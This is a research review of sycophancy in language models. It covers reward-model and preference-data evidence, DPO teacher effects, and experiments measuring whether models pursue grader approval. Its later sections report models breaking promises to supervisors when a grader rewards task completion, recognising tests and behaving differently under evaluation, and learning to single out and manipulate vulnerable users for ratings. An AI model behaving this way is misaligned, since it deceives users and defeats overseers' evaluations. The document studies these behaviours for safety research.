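In another test by Sharma and colleagues, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun looks yellow from space, and asked what the assistant thought. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me," 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the most believable misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

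The 95% figure is weak evidence about agreement. A bare correction explains nothing, so a reward model that favors explanations would give it a low score regardless of who was right. The 45% figure comes from a fairer but still uneven comparison. The researchers instructed a model to write deceptive paragraphs and kept the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by a reward model, but they did not select the corrections this way.

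They also showed these persuasive replies and the explained corrections to crowdworkers, collecting five judgments on each misconception. The workers had not stated the misconception themselves and were told not to look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was more believable.

Both rater-based accounts predict that pattern. A rater who had always thought the sun was yellow would make the same choice as one whom the fluent paragraph had just persuaded, so the test can't distinguish the two accounts. It does show that independent people who have no way to check mostly favor the truth, even over an answer designed to fool them. If ordinary labels reward wrong agreement, they probably do so only modestly or only for certain kinds of claim.

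### One reward model, mixed results

If a reward model favors sycophancy, optimizing an assistant to score well on it should make the assistant more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested this with the Claude 2 reward model, which Anthropic had trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. They reused their tests of tailored feedback, wrong guesses and misattributed poems.

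With best-of-N selection from up to 32 responses, tailored feedback became more common, but the assistant followed fewer of the user's wrong guesses and repeated fewer of their mistakes about poets. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, both tailored feedback and repeated mistakes about poets became more common. An older Anthropic model, trained against a different reward model, became more sycophantic in its feedback and answers, with no clear trend in how often it repeated mistakes about poets.

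Only tailored feedback rose in all three cases, which fits the idea that labels do the most harm where checking is hardest. The other results are harder to explain by labels alone, because the same reward model reduced one form of sycophancy under best-of-N selection but did not prevent its increase during reinforcement learning. The two methods used different starting models and prompts, which may explain the difference.

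The researchers also put a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for honest answers and the assistant promised them. The same reward model then picked less sycophantic responses. Evidently it could often distinguish the more truthful response, but it gave truth less weight in ordinary conversations.

The gap between the reward model and a perfect judge is clearest on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers drew 4,096 responses from a model instructed to be sycophantic. A perfect judge would have found a truthful response in that pool for about 75% of these misconceptions, but the Claude 2 reward model chose one for only about 25%. Selection still reduced sycophancy overall, so this reward model did penalize it, but too weakly to remove it.

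### Separating right users from wrong ones

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by a team at Meta, addresses the main gap in the regression by assessing whether the user's claim deserved agreement. An AI grader labelled the claims in about 42,000 examples from three human preference datasets, using categories such as valid, invalid and contested. It also rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

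People preferred the more validating response more often than the less validating one in all three datasets, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. These margins were often largest where agreement was appropriate, and the researchers conclude that the data weaken the idea that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter.

The large margin on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena (+23.4, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment) is an exception. In Chatbot Arena, the preference also depended on how the user seemed to feel about criticism. When the claim was invalid but the user welcomed disagreement, people favored the less validating response by 3.5 points.

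The researchers also report how often people preferred a response that agreed when it should not have. These margins look tiny, at +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. But in at least 80% of pairs the two responses did not differ in this respect, and such pairs can't show a preference either way. The picture changes if only the pairs that do differ count:

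| Dataset | Wins for the response that wrongly agreed, when the other did not | Wins for the response that wrongly contradicted, when the other did not |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

A win rate of 55 to 58% is close to the 56% in the Great Wall example, where strong optimization raised agreement with mistaken users from 30% to 53%. So the bias in two of these datasets may be large enough to matter, even though it looks negligible when averaged over all pairs. Community Alignment shows that human labels don't have to contain this bias.

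However, the responses in these ordinary pairs differ in many ways besides agreement, so one that wrongly agreed may have won because it was clearer. The grading is also uncertain, since any two of the three AI graders that the researchers compared gave the same verdict on which response was more validating, or that neither was, in only 54 to 61% of pairs. Still, all three graders' verdicts gave a positive overall margin in every dataset.

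The margin varies even within Community Alignment. Among its American annotators, the margin was +10.1 on invalid factual claims but −14.2 on contested beliefs that users held about themselves. Some of these groups contain only a few hundred comparisons, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

### How warranted agreement could teach a habit

Labels that reward only deserved agreement could still produce a sycophantic model, as the Meta researchers point out. This is the beekeeper problem again, except that the raters judge well and the reward model can't distinguish deserved agreement from undeserved agreement.

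Suppose 75% of users who state a belief are right. Raters choose the agreeing response 80% of the time when the user is right, and the correcting response 80% of the time when the user is wrong. These labels are good, but a reward model that can't tell which beliefs are true can only learn that agreement wins 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of comparisons. It learns to favor agreement by ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62 with every user, including the mistaken ones, for whom the labels favored correction by 1.39. At optimization strength 4, an assistant that had agreed with 30% of mistaken users would agree with about 84% of them.

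If a dataset had equal numbers of right and wrong users, agreement would win exactly half the comparisons, and the model would not learn to favor it. For this reason, *From Preference Data to Personalization* suggests, as one remedy, checking how a dataset divides between valid and invalid claims and reweighting it before training. A reward model that could detect users' errors would not need this balance, so sycophancy should be worst on subjects where the reward model detects errors least reliably.

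People's dislike of being wrongly corrected adds to the pressure to agree. In all three datasets, when only one response in a comparison wrongly contradicted the user, it usually lost, but when only one wrongly agreed, it won at least half the time. An assistant that can't tell whether a user is right would therefore usually earn more approval by agreeing. The Meta team examined these labels but didn't train a model on them, so nobody has confirmed that they have this effect.

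### Sycophancy from labels that oppose it

Blank and colleagues trained models on preference labels that no human rater had made. Half of OLMo 3's preference pairs simply favored the larger of two models. In those pairs, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the chosen response, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The developers reasoned that the model being trained could learn from the difference in quality. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on the full dataset raised the rate at which OLMo 3 dropped correct answers from 12% to 32%.

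The preference pairs contain almost nothing that looks like the cause of sycophancy. Only 4% involve more than one exchange, and the user corrects the assistant on a fact in just 11 pairs. The researchers found no example of an assistant wrongly giving in. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 score how much each response endorsed the user's stance, and found about as much agreement in the rejected responses as in the chosen ones.

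When exactly one of the two responses endorsed the premise, it was the chosen response 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. By this measure, the labels penalized wrong agreement far more consistently than the human datasets did, yet the model still became more sycophantic. The habit described above doesn't explain the increase either, because a general preference for agreement would not have fit these labels.

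The explanation Blank and colleagues offer starts from what DPO has to learn. If model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one, the best clue to a response's label is how much likelier C was to write it than R. The reward that best fits the labels is therefore

$$r(x,y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two teacher models give to the response. Putting this reward into the exact solution from the amplification account gives

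$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{k}$$

The student moves toward whatever C does more often than R, whether or not anyone wanted it. Qwen3-32B (C) gave in and dropped correct answers 13.6% of the time, compared with 0.6% for Qwen3-0.6B (R), so its odds of giving in were about 26 times as high. At an optimization strength of one-third, the formula would multiply the student's odds of giving in by about 3, raising its rate from 12% to about 29%.

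This also explains why the student gave in more than twice as often as its more sycophantic teacher. It learned from the ratio between the two teachers' rates, which can be large even when both rates are low. Fine-tuning the student on the chosen responses alone raised sycophancy less than half as much. Six other training methods that contrast chosen with rejected responses raised it at least as much as DPO did.

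With the labels swapped so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses were the chosen ones, DPO lowered the student's sycophancy rate from 12.5% to 0.6%. Across 15 pairings of teachers from three model families, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates, though the pattern did not hold for every pairing.

| Writer of chosen responses (its own rate) | Writer of rejected responses (its own rate) | Student's rate after DPO |
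|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

The OLMo 2 pairings are good evidence for the account because the smaller, weaker teacher was more sycophantic. Choosing its responses raised the student's rate, so the effect doesn't come simply from preferring the stronger model. But the last two rows don't fit the account. Qwen3-14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet choosing its responses nearly doubled the student's rate. Some other difference between larger and smaller Qwen models must also make a student more sycophantic.

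The formula also describes only how the student changes on prompts like those in training, and hardly any of those involved a user who objected. The difference between the teachers can affect such conversations only if the changes that make a student write more like Qwen3-32B on ordinary prompts also make it behave more like Qwen3-32B when a user objects. The experiments show that this happens, but not how. Blank and colleagues found that the influence was spread thinly over the whole dataset. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs did not remove the sycophancy, and 75,000 pairs drawn at random were enough to produce all of it.

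Reversing the labels didn't solve the problem either. The reversed student's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 56% to 39%, partly because it often failed to reach an answer within the space allowed. It also still switched 82% of its correct answers when the user named a wrong option. The student had switched 97.5% of the time on such challenges before DPO and 96.7% after DPO with the original labels, so the increase from 12% to 32% applies only to objections that name no alternative.

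### What this does to the accounts based on raters

When labels simply record which model wrote which response, a rater's mistaken belief or limited view can't have shaped them. So for one form of sycophancy, preference labels don't have to reward wrong agreement. Few labels in this dataset favored a mistaken user, so correcting all of them would have changed the data little.

The result also helps explain why nearly the same training made OLMo 3 more sycophantic and Tülu 3 slightly less so. Tülu 3's developers drew responses from many models and used GPT-4 to judge them. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but had the two Qwen models write the responses, its sycophancy rate rose from 11% to 27%. They recommend that the chosen and rejected responses come from about equally sycophantic models, which developers can approximate by drawing responses from a large mixture of models.

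Human approval could still be the original source if the teacher, Qwen3-32B, learned to give in by pleasing raters, but the experiment can't trace where the teacher's habit came from. It also covers only factual questions and students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so preference labels may well be necessary to produce inflated praise or mirrored opinions.

### Judges with instructions to be supportive

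With AI judges, researchers can change what the labels reward while holding almost everything else fixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* took 20 values that seemed likely to favor sycophancy, including empathy, courtesy and supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write a grading guide for each. Although the request didn't mention sycophancy, the guide for supportiveness included an instruction to penalize responses that "challenge the user's position".

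They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning. For each value, they trained one copy with a judge that emphasized it and another with a judge that favored its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies whose judges emphasized the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the copies whose judges favored the opposites and 37.9% for a copy with a neutral judge. Emphasizing the value led to more inappropriate agreement than favoring its opposite for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

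The average gap grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000, as the amplification account predicts. The effect is still small, and the researchers had picked the values to produce it. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment does show that a judge can reward wrong agreement without anyone intending it, when a reasonable word like "supportive" turns into a rule against disagreeing.

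Telling the judge to avoid sycophancy may not be enough. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the choices that Gemma, Google's open model, made when guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because the reward model scores responses on named traits, a developer can see the unwanted weight and constrain it to zero or below.

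Some inappropriate agreement does not require preference labels. Across 14 fully trained models, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies had prompt authors and independent raters label the same pairs, so the author-coupling conjecture of Shapira and colleagues remains untested.

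A direct test would have people ask an assistant about beliefs they sincerely hold, some of them mistaken. One model would write both an agreeing and a correcting response to each question, at similar length and in a similar tone, so that differences between the models writing the responses could not affect the labels. The people who asked the questions and a group of independent raters would label the same pairs, both with and without good sources and time to read them. The researchers would then train four copies of the same assistant, one on each set of labels, keeping everything else the same.

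The belief-matching account makes definite predictions for this design. Take the numbers from the Great Wall example, in which 60% of independent raters share the error, all of the mistaken authors do, and everyone follows their own belief 80% of the time. Suppose also that reading the sources changes half of the mistaken minds. An assistant that starts by agreeing with 30% of mistaken users would then end up, at optimization strength 1, agreeing with the following shares:

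| Who labels the responses | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Independent raters | 35% | 21% |
| The authors of the prompts | 63% | 30% |

If authors resent being corrected even after the sources have convinced them, the assistant trained on their informed labels would stay well above 30%. If all four assistants ended up equally sycophantic, the differences in their labels would not have mattered. A fifth copy, trained on labels that always favor the true answer, would show how much sycophancy remains when the labels don't reward it.

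No published study appears to have done this. Recruiting may be the hardest part, because participants must sincerely hold their beliefs, and asking them to state their misconceptions would reveal what is being tested. Researchers could survey a large group about common beliefs, true and false, then some weeks later invite respondents to ask an assistant about a subject on which they had answered confidently.

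## Does the trained model pursue approval?

When an assistant agrees with a user that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, it may be acting out of habit, because agreeing with users earned reward in training. Or it may be pursuing approval, and write whatever it thinks its evaluator would reward. The answer is the same in both cases as long as the evaluator rewards agreement. If the developer began to reward corrections, only a model that pursues approval would start correcting users as soon as it learned of the change.

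### Habit and aim

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the pursuit of approval reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor on a released product. The definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that use it to get something else, such as protection from being modified.

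Sycophancy is not in itself evidence that a model aims for approval, because it could also be a habit, which requires a much simpler mechanism. In a well-known experiment, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and it learned to run right. Soubki and colleagues found that traits accompanying rewarded actions spread even in a table of probabilities, which cannot represent a grader.

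A model that seeks approval does not always behave badly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could cheat on a programming task by writing in the test answers. It reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it solves the problem properly. Meinke, who worked on the reward-seeking research, sometimes calls the trait "grader-sycophancy" because the model may be trying to please an imagined overseer without thinking about training reward. This aim is close to that of Cotra's Sycophants, though Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least as plausible.

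Sycophancy also depends on whose approval the model pursues. If users' own thumbs-up ratings are the reward, pleasing the user is the same as pleasing the grader, but the two goals can conflict when a contractor or a program does the scoring.

### Teaching a model what its grader likes

Højmark's team wanted to change a model's beliefs about its grader and see whether its behavior changed to match. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a world where a claim about the grader's tastes was true. They chose this over describing those tastes in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the description or recognize a test.

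Changing one belief wasn't enough. If a model learns that its grader likes a certain style of code and adopts that style, it may have inferred that users like it too. The researchers therefore set the grader against a rival. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred style $f$ and the rival preferred the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. Their measure was

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

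where $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the rival. If the first copy uses $f$ 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favor. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law on neutral matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later copies tended to side with the grader more often. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so later training had not simply made the model more responsive to whatever the documents described.

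They then made the conflict about honesty. In one programming task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't finish the job without that tool. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on this research, gives these rates of promise-breaking:

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
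|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early copy and about 68 in the late one. A habit of finishing tasks by any means would have produced similar rates in both columns.

The rise was less consistent on two of the four main coding tests, where the gap grew against some rivals but not clearly against others. The rise might also occur because later copies absorb the documents better or, since they reason for longer, are more likely to recall them. The researchers checked for such effects and found none that adequately explained the rise. They measured a model in training, so the o3 that OpenAI released may have behaved differently.

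The larger limitation for sycophancy is that this evidence comes from programming tasks. The paper acknowledges that a model may rely on rules of thumb for satisfying users in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. A model could then pursue its score when writing code but flatter people in chat out of habit.

Meinke believes that current models have mostly become reward-seeking. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on OLMo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and didn't find the effect. Yang and colleagues had found that OLMo 3's mirroring of users' opinions rose most during that stage. If the stage didn't make OLMo try harder to please its grader, the extra mirroring was probably not an attempt to please it. However, one course project is weak evidence for this,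 and the o3 training run was very different.

The kind of reinforcement learning seems to matter. Redwood Research had trained two open models to exploit flaws in their tests, and Højmark's team compared them with the originals. For one of the coding styles, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

### Why varied training could favor an aim

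Apollo Research published the Trait Selection Decomposition framework in December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, divided equally among $n$ environments, and each round multiplies the weight of every strategy that succeeds in that round's environment by $e^{0.02}$, or about 1.02. Each environment has its own habit, which succeeds only there. The strategy of working out what the grader wants succeeds everywhere, but starts with a millionth of the weight of any habit. Training multiplies its weight relative to each habit by $e^{20(1-1/n)}$.

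| Environments | Final odds of reward-seeking against the local habit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 to 45 |
| 4 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 66 to 1 |

The total amount of training is the same in every row. *Physics of RL*, which uses an earlier toy model, similarly finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate even if it starts out rarer.

Agreeing with users is a broader habit than the ones in this example. It can win approval in conversations about law, poetry or sport, so adding more topics to training would not by itself discourage it. Adding many tasks where agreement fails, such as mathematics checked by a program, would put it at a disadvantage. This is a sensible way to weaken sycophancy, but the same mix of tasks could favor a model that detects who is grading and adapts.

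### Correcting users to please a grader

A model that pursues its grader's approval has no particular reason to flatter users. If it predicts that the grader checks facts, it should tell the user that the Great Wall can't be seen from the Moon, even if that annoys the user. The late copy of o3 changed its behavior in a similar way, keeping most of its promises after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. More reward-seeking could therefore reduce sycophancy, as long as the grader rewards accuracy and the model has learned that it does.

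Claude Fable 5 may be an example. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites results from Anthropic in which steering the model's internal activity against its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. In the test described earlier, the same model showed almost no pandering to users who were mostly seeking an answer. A model that had simply learned to be accurate would do equally well on that test, so the two results are consistent with the model pursuing approval but don't establish that it does.

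Accuracy that depends on a grader is also fragile. If the grader couldn't check the facts, a model pursuing approval would do best to write whatever looked right. If it expected to be rewarded for satisfying users, it would go back to agreeing with them. If it believed that nobody was grading, its pursuit of approval would give it no reason to be accurate or to agree.

This creates a problem for sycophancy tests, because they have graders too. A reward-seeking model that recognized a test would correct the user during it but might flatter the next user. Models sometimes recognize such tests. In one transcript that Højmark's team published, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and users as a test and chose the style that users preferred. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of other alignment tests. Training against sycophancy could fail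 in the same way if the model learned only when flattery lowers its reward.

### Users whose approval is easier to win

Williams and Carroll (2024) studied approval from users themselves in an earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models of that period on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. At that rate, a developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

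A model that treats users differently according to what wins their approval seems more likely to be pursuing approval than one that flatters everybody. But training can also teach a model to respond to signs of vulnerability with manipulation, even if it has no representation of anyone's approval. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have had to change what the vulnerable users liked and see whether the model changed its tactics without more training.

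OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, which was also trained to earn good ratings from users, doesn't show whether the model flattered users out of habit or to win approval either. Højmark and colleagues later changed a model's beliefs about what earns approval without rewarding any new behavior, but those beliefs were about graders of code, not users in conversation.

The best evidence on conversation is still the audience test, in which models moved about as far toward the user's false claim when the answer was hidden from the user. Habit or misplaced trust therefore fits deference on facts better than pursuit of the user's approval does. The test can't rule out that models aim to please a grader, and it doesn't cover praise, where pleasing the user is a more natural explanation.

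### An experiment on a deployed assistant

Researchers could adapt the method used on o3 to study sycophancy. They would make four copies of a finished assistant and fine-tune each on invented documents about the graders who score its conversations and the people who use it. The documents would describe what each group likes when a user is mistaken. They should never show an AI system agreeing or disagreeing with anyone, because the model might imitate what it reads.

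Each copy would then talk to the same mistaken users, with no mention of graders in the prompt. The table shows how often it should agree with them:

| What drives the agreement | Both like agreement | Only graders like agreement | Only users like agreement | Both like correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Often | Often | Often | Often |
| Aim to please the grader | Often | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
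| Aim to please the user | Often | Rarely | Often | Rarely |

Real assistants may have a mixture of these. Suppose a copy agreed with 40% of mistaken users when it believed that both users and graders liked agreement, 15% when it believed that only users did, and 15% when it believed that neither did. Beliefs about graders would explain the 25-point drop, and beliefs about users would explain none of it. The remaining 15% would come from habit or from too much trust in the user's claims. Attributing the same claims to a third party would help to separate those two causes.

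The researchers should compare the copies with one another, not just with the original assistant. In the promise experiment, the early copy of o3 broke far fewer promises after either set of documents than it had before, perhaps because both sets contained so much about honesty. The researchers should also include users who are right, in case a copy that believes its grader likes correction starts contradicting everyone.

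Another check is whether the method can detect an aim to please users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four tests the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader over users. The original model had leaned toward the grader, and the training to please users had worked least well of the three. Before concluding that an assistant doesn't pursue users' approval, researchers would need to show that the experiment can identify a model deliberately trained to seek it in conversation.
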